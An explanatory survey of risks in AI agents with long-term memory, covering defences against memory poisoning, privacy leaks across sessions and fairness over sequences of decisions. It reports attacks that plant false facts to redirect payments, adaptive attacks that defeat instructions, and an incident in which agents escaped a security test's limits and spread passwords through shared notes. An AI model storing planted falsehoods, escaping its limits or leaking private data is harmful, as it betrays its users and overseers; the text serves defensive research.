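A model trained to refuse hostile instructions may still accept a false statement. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six recent models on planted documents in a simulated back office. The five commercial models stored something from 12% of the documents that worded the false item as a blunt command (34 of 290) and from 53% of those that stated it as a plain fact (132 of 250).

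### Controlling what an agent may write

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to form memories from outside documents. The most effective instructions that Pulipaka and colleagues tested cut the write rate for attack goals about speech to 6.2% or less in all six models, which still saved what users asked them to save. But when the researchers adapted the attack to these instructions, the rate for Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

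A filter can instead examine the text before the agent reads or stores it. Dash and colleagues tested four injection detectors. The best caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts, while the worst caught 23% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless texts. The best detector caught 42.5% of the attacks that lacked an obvious sign such as a command, and retraining it on memory poisoning did not help.

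*Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a filter that caught 83% of indirect injections but refused none of 360 false memories. This is unsurprising, because a filter can't tell from the text alone whether, for example, a supplier's new bank account number is genuine.

An agent that is cautious about what it stores can lack information it later needs. In Motwani's test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna stored none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents. Even with no attacker and no added defence, it lacked the detail it needed for 5% of requests.

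### Recording where a memory came from

A record's source may indicate how far to trust it, even when its content doesn't show whether it is false. The harness can mark what the user says as trusted and what the agent learns from outside documents as untrusted. However, these labels can be lost when the agent rewrites what it reads. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a hostile web page, so that the note looks like the agent's own work. The paper proposes marking every note derived from an untrusted page as untrusted too.

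*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) defends memory with signed records and a graph of which memories influenced each new one. The system cut attack success to zero on three sets of attacks and added less than a millisecond per operation. Ouyang and Hou measured this in a deterministic setup that isolates the mechanism, so it may work less well in a live agent.

Motwani compared two ways of using source labels, showing them to the model and having the harness enforce them. Each model went through 60 sessions with 150 planted items meant to redirect payments or send data to outsiders. The table shows how many items later caused a wrong action.

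| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but not for Terra or Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Enforcement is safer because a developer may later switch models.

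Labels can also make the user's own statements look untrusted. In the version without enforcement, the harness merged records on the same subject and gave the result the lowest level of trust. A careful model then asked the user for details they had already supplied. With no attacker present, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70% of requests without consulting the user, compared with 86% when the harness enforced the labels and kept trusted and untrusted records apart.

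A record of sources also makes repair easier. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Agents without labels still held 67–93% of the false records they had stored, depending on the model, while agents with labels held none. Motwani did not measure how many true records were also removed, and losing them can be a serious problem. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up their own memory, only 56.1% of poisoned cases ended with the false record gone and every needed record intact.

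### Filtering at retrieval

A harness can also let a doubtful record into memory but make it harder to retrieve. *Utility Under Attack* lowered the scores of memories from untrusted sources, but found no usable setting. The penalty was 0.245, while relevance to the request could add at most 0.45. An untrusted memory, whether true or false, therefore could not outrank even a moderately relevant trusted one.

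*Forget to Improve* (2026) had better results with small models. Scoring memories partly by their source cut the success rate of injected records from about 80% to zero, although the rate rose somewhat when an attacker forged the source.

The retrieval method also affects how many false records reach the agent. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a search that always returned the five most similar memories retrieved 98–99% of the false records about actions, even when the request was unrelated to them. When a separate model selected the relevant memories instead, it retrieved 13–18% of these records for unrelated requests. This method requires an extra model call and offers little protection when the request is related to the false records, because the model then selected 94–98% of them.

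### Asking before acting

The last chance to stop an attack is just before the agent acts. In Motwani's enforced version, an untrusted memory could not trigger a payment or send data on its own. The user first saw the value and its source, and if the user approved it, the harness stored it as the user's own statement. In the hiring example, the manager would have to confirm once that the company no longer checks references for the agency's candidates.

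When a simulated user mistakenly approved one bad request in ten, planted items succeeded with only one of the six models, Llama, and only through those approvals. When the user approved half of the bad requests, attacks succeeded 15% of the time with Llama and 4% with Terra. The other four models almost never proposed using an untrusted value, so the user rarely had a bad request to approve.

With no attacker present, the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user fell from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. Each run had 105 such requests and relied on 15 genuine facts from outside documents. Each fact needed one exchange with the user, and 15 is 14% of 105. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts, not the number of requests. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real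 user might look it up in the same fraudulent email.

### Do real attackers have a harder time?

These tests leave out some obstacles an attacker would face. They assume that the agent reads the hostile document, and the highest rates come from later requests on the same subject. A realistic estimate would multiply the three rates by the chance that the agent reads the text. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. That agent had explicit instructions not to reveal secrets or change its own files in response to an email, and the challenge did not test whether it would treat a false statement as true.

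Real memories also contain many harmless records that compete for retrieval. When Yang and colleagues first gave each agent about 50 harmless conversations to remember, the attack affected 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. One system, Letta, retrieved the false record in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and no attack on it succeeded.

But a low rate per task can add up. The memory system with the 5.3% rate had at least one successful attack in 45% of runs, because runs averaged about 21 later tasks. Some tests also make attacks harder than they would be in practice. Motwani's planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defences, so the rates without enforcement are lower bounds.

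Agents also differ greatly in how likely they are to encounter hostile text. One that works only on its owner's files may never read a hostile document, but the hiring assistant reads about 150 applications from strangers, some of whom would gain from a false line in its memory.

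## Privacy when an agent remembers and combines information

The hiring assistant's memory also contains true facts about the applicants, including any reasons they gave for needing a particular interview date. The assistant can pass these facts to the wrong person even without an attacker. Classical definitions of privacy don't fit this risk well, because researchers wrote them for statistics and models built from many people's records.

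### Privacy of a trained model

A model's weights depend on its training examples, and outsiders can sometimes recover information about those examples. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce its training text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating text in bulk and picking out the passages it had probably memorised, which included names and contact details. In membership inference, the attacker has a person's record and tests whether the training data included it by comparing how confidently the model responds to that record and to records it has never seen. If the training data came from a hospital, a match reveals that the person was a patient there.

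Differential privacy limits what such attacks can reveal about any one person. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases something computed from it, such as a count or a trained model. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

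A small ε means that the output would be nearly as likely without a given person's record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any output is at most 10.5% more likely with the record than without it. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a particular person is in the data can become at most 52.5% sure.

Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose a hospital reports how many of its patients have diabetes, with enough noise for ε = 0.1. A single answer is typically off by about 14 patients, which hides any one person. But if the hospital adds fresh noise each time, someone who asks 50 times and averages the answers will typically be off by only about 2 patients.

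Composition theorems put a limit on this loss. Under basic composition the ε values simply add up, so 50 releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 5. The attacker who started out 50% sure could now become 99.3% sure. Advanced composition gives a lower total in exchange for a small extra allowance δ′. For k releases,

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 50 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, this is 3.39 + 0.53, or about 3.9. The total is lower because the noise is unlikely to help the attacker in nearly every release. For fewer than 29 releases at these settings, basic composition gives the tighter limit.

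An agent that writes 50 emails with one person's file in its memory can likewise reveal a little more in each email. The composition theorems guarantee nothing about the agent, because they add up limits already proved for each release, and an ordinary agent has no such limits. A language model samples its output at random, but nobody has tuned that randomness to hide a record. If the file names a rare illness, an email that mentions the illness could be a million times more likely with the file than without it.

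Differential privacy would also be the wrong goal for much of an agent's work. It hides whether any one person's record was in the data, but an agent deciding whether to invite an applicant to an interview has to use that applicant's record. An agent needs a rule for which facts to use and which to leave out.

### Contextual integrity

The most widely used rule of this kind is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. It holds that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the context it came from, so the same fact can be fine to share with one person and wrong to share with another. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may be shared.

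Suppose an applicant asks the hiring assistant for an afternoon interview because she has dialysis in the mornings. The assistant saves this to memory and two weeks later includes it in a candidate summary for the interview panel.

| Parameter | Her email | The later summary |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The applicant | The applicant |
| Sender | The applicant | The assistant |
| Recipient | The recruitment office | The interview panel |
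| Information type | Health | Health |
| Transmission principle | Only for arranging the interview | For choosing between candidates |

Both columns contain the same fact, so a filter that checks only for health information can't distinguish the two flows. If the filter blocked both, the assistant could not read her request. The panel needs to know that she is free in the afternoons but not why.

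*It Takes Two* (2026) turns this into a condition inspired by differential privacy. For a task T, let A be the information the task needs and D the other information the agent holds. An ideal agent π would satisfy

π(y | A, D, T) = π(y | A, T)

for every reply y, so adding D would not change its replies at all. This is stricter than differential privacy with a small ε, but it applies only to D. The difficulty is in deciding what belongs in D, because this changes with every task and people disagree about it.

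### Leaks that add up over many tasks

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make this distinction. They invented 10 people with an average of 147 remembered facts each, about topics such as health, money, housing and relationships. They then asked a model to write messages on each person's behalf, for instance to a landlord, bank or employer, and gave it all of that person's memories with each request.

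The researchers had GPT-5 judge which facts belonged in each message from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it. They counted only facts on which all the judgements agreed. On average, a message needed about 7 of the facts and should have left out about 84.

A fact counts as leaked if the model reveals it in at least one message that should have left it out. If each attempt has a chance p of leaking the fact, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This measure can't fall as use increases, so the important result is how fast it rises. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running each request five times raised it to 25.1%.

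The figure would have stayed at 9.6% if the model had leaked the same facts in every run, and would have reached about 40% if every fact had been equally likely to leak. The result lies in between, so some facts were much more likely to leak than others, but a single run still missed most of the facts that five runs revealed.

Models usually picked the right subject but shared too much about it. Writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and, over five runs, leaked 14.3% of those it didn't need. In stranger cases, a message to a landlord mentioned that the writer had lost a nursing licence, and one to an emergency room listed a withheld bonus. Leaks became more common when the researchers added irrelevant facts to memory while keeping the number of necessary facts the same.

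Across the eight models tested, the share of facts leaked over five runs ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen3 32B. GPT-4o also included the smallest share of the necessary information (44%), and telling GPT-5 to be more careful made it leave out necessary facts too. Newer models have since replaced all eight. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the benchmark for its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only when read together and much of the released data lacks labels.

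Training can reduce these leaks. In *It Takes Two*, a model first writes out why each fact should or should not go to the recipient. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one given the reasons for sharing and the other given the reasons for withholding. The model is trained towards replies to which both copies assign high probability. On the CIMemories test, the trained version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had leaked less than 5% of the facts after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model and about 21% for one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

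On a separate test, the trained model's score for including necessary information hardly changed (from 65.8% to 64.1%), so its low leak rate probably doesn't come mainly from sharing less of everything. But the training helped much less on PrivacyLens, a test with tool-using agents, where the leak rate fell only from 56.6% to 47.1%. Other training can make privacy worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may bring up private matters where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

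### Current agents

The models in CIMemories wrote single messages and used no tools. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search through email, documents, calendars and other applications before they write anything. Their benchmark, AgentCIScope, has 936 tasks in 11 applications. They ran 12 agents on it, built from eight recent models and four harnesses.

In a task that closely resembles the hiring assistant's work, an agent working for a recruiting coordinator had to email an engineering manager about each candidate's status. The files it read included a note that one candidate had disclosed a minor criminal conviction from 2017 during pre-employment screening. An agent running GPT-6 Astra copied this into its email, although the manager was entitled only to the candidate's status and qualifications.

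The agents completed at least 93.8% of the tasks but leaked protected information in many of them. In a single run, the leak rate ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's harness. The harness also affected the leak rate, since Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw.

These rates do not measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had already leaked something. They also worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a complete summary in the source's own words. The benchmark is more useful for comparing agents and kinds of information. Agents leaked obviously sensitive facts less often, revealing 17.1% of credit card details compared with 84.7% of personal preferences. But some preferences may be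 harmless to share. A person who checked the labels thought a hotel could properly know some of its guests' preferences.

Longer runs leaked about as much as shorter ones. For most agents, the share of protected facts leaked differed by less than 5% between the shortest fifth of runs and the longest fifth. In the arithmetic chains described earlier, by contrast, the risk of error rose during a run. Repeating a task mattered more than run length, as the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher over five runs than in one.

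### Conversations between agents

An agent that talks to another agent has several chances to reveal private information in a single task. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) used the CIMemories profiles to set up 4,410 pairings in which one agent contacts another on its user's behalf. Each agent has its own memories, and the second might act as a landlord or a psychiatrist.

For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, the share of inappropriate facts leaked rose from about 1.6% in one-turn conversations to about 4.9% in six-turn ones. Qwen3-8B hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below about 1% at both lengths. In the long conversations, most models leaked most in the first turn or two and less after that, so the total rose because there were more turns.

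Models that shared more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. Reasoning did not help Qwen3-8B, which leaked 2.2% with reasoning and 1.8% without it. Mireshghallah and colleagues had found that reasoning reduced leaks in a larger Qwen3 model, so it is unclear whether reasoning protects privacy in general.

### Shared memory

Colleagues who share an agent system can also learn things through its memory. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) labels each fact in its 265 workplace scenarios by whether the task needs it and which employees may see it. For example, everyone on a hospital's discharge team may need to know that a patient has support at home, but only some of them should see a private detail attached to that fact.

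In one experiment, each employee had their own agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents messaged each other to complete a task. When each agent was also given a private memory and access to a shared one, the agents gathered more of the information they needed and sent fewer messages. Under the strictest privacy instructions, the share of irrelevant facts that leaked through messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%.

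With memory, agents stored restricted facts where other employees' agents could read them. The share of restricted facts exposed to the wrong employee, in either messages or memory, rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instructions. Anyone who monitored only the messages would have concluded that memory improved privacy. Exposure in memory is less serious than a message to a colleague, because the colleague's agent may never retrieve the fact, but the fact can come up in any later task.

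Agents can create a shared memory without anyone planning it. KC and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a security test. Some left notes in shared file storage, and agents working on other tasks found the notes. Exposed passwords spread this way.

A harness can prevent some of this exposure by checking who is present before it gives the model a memory. In Liu's design, each record keeps a list of the people who were in the conversation it came from. If V is the set of people who will see the current conversation and Aud(F) is the list attached to fact F, the harness adds F to the context only when

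V ⊆ Aud(F).

Something a user said in a private chat therefore can't enter a group chat, but in a later private chat the agent can still use what that person said in the group. If the harness can't tell who is present, it uses only public records. In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. The rule guarantees this for any model, as long as the lists are right.

But the rule checks only one of the five parameters, the recipient. In Liu's design, the agent's owner may see everything, so if the hiring manager owned the assistant, the rule would not keep the dialysis note from her. The rule also can't stop an agent from using a fact for a new purpose with the same people. Gupta and colleagues found that this kind of judgement is hard for models. With all the facts in one agent's context, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never used personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it used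 35.7% of the private details attached to facts it needed.

### Secrets that no session contains

In all these tests, somebody had told the agent the secret, but an agent with memory can also piece together a secret that nobody told it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this cross-session inference in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*. In their example, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, she mentions the code she used to book it. Later, she comes across a public directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. Each session is harmless on its own, but together they reveal that she is attending counselling at that clinic on that date. When she later makes an ordinary request, such as for a packing list, the agent may mention the counselling.

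Their benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases of this kind. Each has four or five sessions, a later task, and a hidden fact that the task doesn't require. The hidden fact links a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date. The researchers accepted a case only if at least two of three models recovered the hidden fact from all the sessions together. All three also had to agree that no single session revealed it and that it couldn't be recovered if one of the links between sessions was broken.

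They then gave the sessions, in order, to six memory systems. Each system wrote its own records and retrieved up to five of them for the task. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote every answer after receiving a short instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. Each system attempted each case three times. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of the three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

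| What the model received | All three details present | Disclosed from retrieved records | Disclosed from the whole memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| LangMem | 60.2% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Full text of every session | 100% | 22.9% | – |

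The second column shows how often the retrieved records contained the service, the place and the date. The model never disclosed the secret when it had no history. It disclosed the secret less often with every memory system than with the full history, but not necessarily because the systems protected it. LangMem had the lowest rate partly because it often failed to keep the details, which an agent might need for legitimate work. When the researchers gave the model everything in memory instead of the retrieved records, disclosure rose for all six systems.

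Missing details can't explain all of the difference. A-Mem and MemGPT always supplied the service, the place and the date, yet their rates were about half the rate with the full history. The model also had to connect the three details to the same person. To test this, the researchers replaced each name or code shared between records with a different label in each place it appeared. They compared only the 207 cases in which all three details were visible both before and after the change.

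| What the model received | Disclosed with links | Disclosed without links |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| MemGPT | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| Full history, one session per item | 25.6% | 8.7% |

This is strong evidence that the links themselves matter, because the sensitive details were still visible. A privacy test that only checks whether a date or a clinic's name appears in memory would have shown no difference between the two versions.

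Memory systems might also make a secret easier to disclose by merging scattered clues into one record. In the 96 cases designed to allow this, however, the six systems disclosed the secret only 28% as often as the full history did, compared with 55% in the 96 cases with clues in separate records. Still, 15 of the 40 cases in which A-Mem disclosed the secret did not count as disclosed with the full history, so memory may expose some secrets that the original conversations would not.

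The percentages may not apply to leading agents. Qwen3.5-9B completed at most about 20% of the tasks with any of the six systems. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with other models of up to 31 billion parameters, none of which was among the strongest available. Disclosure occurred with every combination of system and model, at rates from 0.7% to 20.1%.

### Why a filter at the moment of writing fails

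Checking each record for sensitive content before the agent stores it can't protect the secret in MemJoin, because four records together imply the secret but no single record does. When the agent writes the first record, which may be an ordinary appointment date, the other three don't exist yet. To be sure of protecting the secret, a filter would have to block every appointment date, along with everything else that might later help reveal a secret.

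A better filter would compare each new record with everything already in memory. When r₄ arrives, all the clues are present, so a capable model could in principle infer s. The search would be large, since a memory of 1,000 records contains about 41 billion groups of four, although most of those groups would consist of unrelated records. The larger problem is that the filter still couldn't determine whether s needed protection. Under contextual integrity, this depends on the recipient and the purpose. The user may want the agent to mention her counselling appointment to the clinic but not to her employer, and when the agent writes the record, it can't predict which of them it will contact.

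Later checks have more information to use. Yang and colleagues tested a second model that checked each finished answer and was told what the task permitted. It reduced disclosure from 13.9% to zero with A-Mem and from 11.1% to 0.3% with MemGPT. Hiding personal details before they reached the answering model also brought disclosure to zero, but with A-Mem the share of completed tasks fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. The second model's success depended on the permissions it received, which in real use a person would have to write or a model would have to guess.

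A check on the finished answer can also miss a secret that the answer only hints at. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. The agent asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The message never mentions diabetes, but the reader can easily guess the diagnosis.

To test how often replies reveal a user's sensitive condition, researchers had another model guess the condition from only the request and the reply. Three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had instructions to protect privacy, and each stated the condition in fewer than 1% of cases. Yet the guessing model identified it in 16.2–25.2% of cases. These figures exclude lucky guesses, which the researchers measured by repeating the test without the sensitive memories. The guessing model had a generous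 three guesses for each of five replies. With one guess per reply, it succeeded in 13.0–21.0% of cases.

Most of these hints were unnecessary. Huang and colleagues counted only tasks that the agent could complete without the sensitive memories. For example, the agent could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without saying what it was for.

### What deletion undoes

Deleting a record stops the agent from using it again but doesn't undo any training on that record. As KC and colleagues point out, a model's weights have no separate entry for each person that somebody could delete.

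Deletion can be especially effective against cross-session inference. In every MemJoin case, breaking one link was enough to hide the secret from the models that checked it. Deleting just the booking code may therefore keep the clinic, the programme and the date private. In a real memory, though, the same link may appear in several records, so deleting one of them may not be enough.

Ding and colleagues noted that copies and summaries are a common obstacle. Some memory systems merge many conversations into a single description of a person. Liu found that such a description doesn't record which conversation each statement came from, so the harness couldn't check the statements one by one and withheld the whole description from everyone except the owner. The same problem affects deletion. If the applicant asks the company to forget her dialysis, the assistant can delete her email and still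 have a summary that describes her as available only in the afternoons for medical reasons. The safe course would be to delete the summary and write a new one from the remaining records, if the harness has kept them. Complete erasure can also conflict with the need to keep logs.

Deleting the assistant's records won't make the interview panel forget what it has read. Yang and colleagues make this point about secrets that an agent has already stated, and it also applies to facts that a recipient has guessed. The same is true in differential privacy. If a hospital destroys its data after 20 releases at ε = 0.1 each, the total privacy loss under basic composition stays at 2 instead of rising to 5 after 50 releases, but it doesn't return to zero. Deleting a record early therefore protects more than deleting it late, and a record that the agent never stored doesn't need to be deleted.

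### If the user supplied every fact

In the counselling example, one could argue that the user has lost no privacy, since she gave the agent the date and the code herself and the directory was public.

This is largely right if she is the only person who reads the answer. A mention of counselling in a packing list may surprise her, but she already knows about the counselling. The remaining risk is that somebody else will see the list.

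The argument fails when the agent writes to someone else, because that person didn't have all the facts or hadn't connected them. KC and colleagues construct a case in which national law allows a cancer survivor to keep the diagnosis from insurers. The survivor, who has switched on a chatbot's memory, tells the chatbot about fears that the cancer will return. Later, the chatbot helps with an insurance form. Its draft refers to regular hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons, though not to cancer. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. The survivor has lost the law's protection, despite having supplied every fact willingly.

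The survivor read the form and chose to submit it, so some of the responsibility shifts to them. Reviewing a draft is a useful safeguard, but each statement in this one is true and looks relevant to a question about health. To spot the problem, the survivor would have to think like an insurer, and people use an assistant partly to avoid that kind of work.

The argument is weakest when the facts concern someone other than the user. The manager uses the hiring assistant, but most of its memory is about applicants. They sent their details to get a job, and they may not know that the company uses an agent or that it keeps notes. The manager's willingness to share what she knows about them isn't their consent. Contextual integrity lists the subject and the sender separately, so it can distinguish the applicants from the manager who shares their information.

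## Fairness over a history of decisions

The hiring assistant handles about 150 applications, so its fairness depends on how its decisions compare. Classical definitions of fairness compare groups at a single moment. An agent with memory decides in sequence, and an early decision can affect how it treats every later applicant.

### Definitions for a single decision

Let D = 1 mean that a system accepts an applicant, let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would do the job well, and let G be the applicant's group, a or b. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in both groups:

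Pr(D = 1 | G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | G = b).

Equalised odds compares only people with the same true outcome:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Good applicants then have the same chance of acceptance whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of poor applicants. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed this rule in 2016, along with a weaker version, equality of opportunity, that covers only good applicants.

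Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, concerns one person at a time. For someone in group a with features x, it requires

Pr(D = 1 if G had been a | x, a) = Pr(D = 1 if G had been b | x, a).

Changing G here also changes everything that G causes. A woman's CV may show a career break that she would not have taken as a man, so the comparison needs a causal model of how sex affects careers. The TrustLLM salary test described earlier doesn't need such a model because it changes only the person's sex.

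Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, but one group has more good applicants than the other. If the system accepts 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the poor ones in both groups, it satisfies equalised odds.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Poor applicants accepted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of accepted applicants who are good | 80% | 50% |

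The system fails demographic parity. Its acceptances are also less reliable for group b, so a manager who noticed this would have reason to distrust its recommendations of people from that group.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of good applicants in a group, TPR and FPR the acceptance rates for good and poor applicants, and PPV the share of accepted applicants who are good. Then

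FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If p differs between groups, at least one of the other three numbers must differ too, unless the system never accepts a poor applicant. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. A score is calibrated if, among people in each group who score 70%, 70% turn out to be good. If a score is calibrated, its average for good applicants and its average for poor applicants cannot both match across the two groups, unless the groups have equal shares of good applicants or the predictions are perfect.

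These proofs treat p as fixed, but a person who gets a job gains experience that helps with the next application. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites a 2024 result that such effects can remove the incompatibility.

### Decisions that change the people or the data

Researchers studied the effects of earlier decisions well before language-model agents existed. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness rules help the groups they are meant to protect. In their model, a bank lends to people above a chosen credit score. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. The average change in a group's score is

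Δμ = Σₓ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is their chance of getting a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, a bank with no fairness constraint will lend only when that chance is above 80%. People between those two levels would benefit on average from loans that the bank refuses, and demographic parity can push the bank to lend to them. But in a group with few high scores, parity can also push the bank to lend to people below two-thirds, and those extra loans make the group worse off.

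Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that demographic parity sometimes causes decline where equality of opportunity does not. Fairness rules are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating the group's ability to repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues found that a fairer policy can also be better for the lender, for instance when lending to borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group makes them cheaper to serve next time than rejecting them would. In their simulations with credit-score data, policies that gave fairness only a little weight did worse than fairer ones once each policy had changed its own applicants. However, a lender that measures success by accuracy can score better because its applicants' prospects have collapsed, which makes them easy to classify.

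Decisions can also distort the data without changing anyone's behaviour. Police record crime mostly where they patrol, so a program that sends patrols to places with recorded crime partly learns from its own choices. Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled this in 2018 with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

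Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and start with one ball each. Each neighbourhood's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on early luck, and there is a 50% chance that one of them ends up with at least three-quarters of the patrols. If one has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets nearly all the patrols. An analyst can correct for this by giving each recorded crime less weight the more likely police were to be there.

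An agent's memory can develop the same problem if the harness favours records that have proved useful before. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for rarely retrieved records so that familiar ones do not displace them.

### Small gaps over many steps

Suppose an agent fills in benefit claims that each take 50 steps. The agent gets 99% of steps right for one group of claimants and 98% for another, perhaps because the second group's documents have an unfamiliar layout. By the basic formula for compounding errors, it completes 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of claims for the first group and 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% for the second.

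US employment guidance offers a rough threshold for gaps like this. The four-fifths rule flags a hiring process if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*). Here the ratio after T steps is (0.98/0.99)ᵀ, which first falls below 0.8 at step 22 and is 0.60 after 50 steps.

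Like the basic formula, this calculation assumes steps are independent and a single error ruins the claim. If the agent instead has a 20% chance of repairing a wrong claim at each step, as in the earlier repair example, about 95% of claims are correct at any time in the first group and 91% in the second. The ratio stays above 0.95 however long the task runs.

The extra errors must also be spread evenly across the second group. Suppose instead that the agent can never read the documents of 1% of that group's claimants, but serves the other 99% as well as the first group. Average accuracy per step is still about 98%, but the ratio between the groups is 0.99 at every length.

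Equal accuracy per step does not guarantee equal results either. If the agent is 99% accurate at each step for everyone, but checking foreign qualifications adds 23 steps, people with those qualifications succeed only 79% as often as others. An auditor should therefore compare the results of completed runs between groups instead of estimating them from per-step accuracy.

### Prejudiced remarks in long-term memory

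In that calculation, the gap at each step stays constant. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory can make a gap grow. They wrote 3,776 scenarios about race, gender, age, socioeconomic status, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. In each one, a model gives a person a score from 0 to 100, such as a salary percentile or a trustworthiness rating. The versions of a scenario differ only in the person's group.

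Each run had 100 turns. At every turn a simulated user asked an exam question, and the memory system stored the exchange. Another model first added a prejudiced remark to the question with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the run. The remark left the question answerable. It might be a complaint that an older colleague could not learn a new tool, patronising concern for some group, or a stereotype presented as a statistic.

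The researchers audited the agent before the first turn and after every 20 turns. During an audit the agent could read its memory, but nothing from the audit entered it, so testing did not affect later turns. They measured how far apart the groups' average scores were:

dispersion = √[(1/K) Σₖ (sₖ − s̄)²],

where K is the number of groups, sₖ is the average score of group k, and s̄ is the mean of those averages. If three groups average 70, 66 and 62, then s̄ is 66 and the dispersion is √[(16 + 0 + 16)/3], or about 3.3. A fair agent would score zero. The measure does not show which group is ahead.

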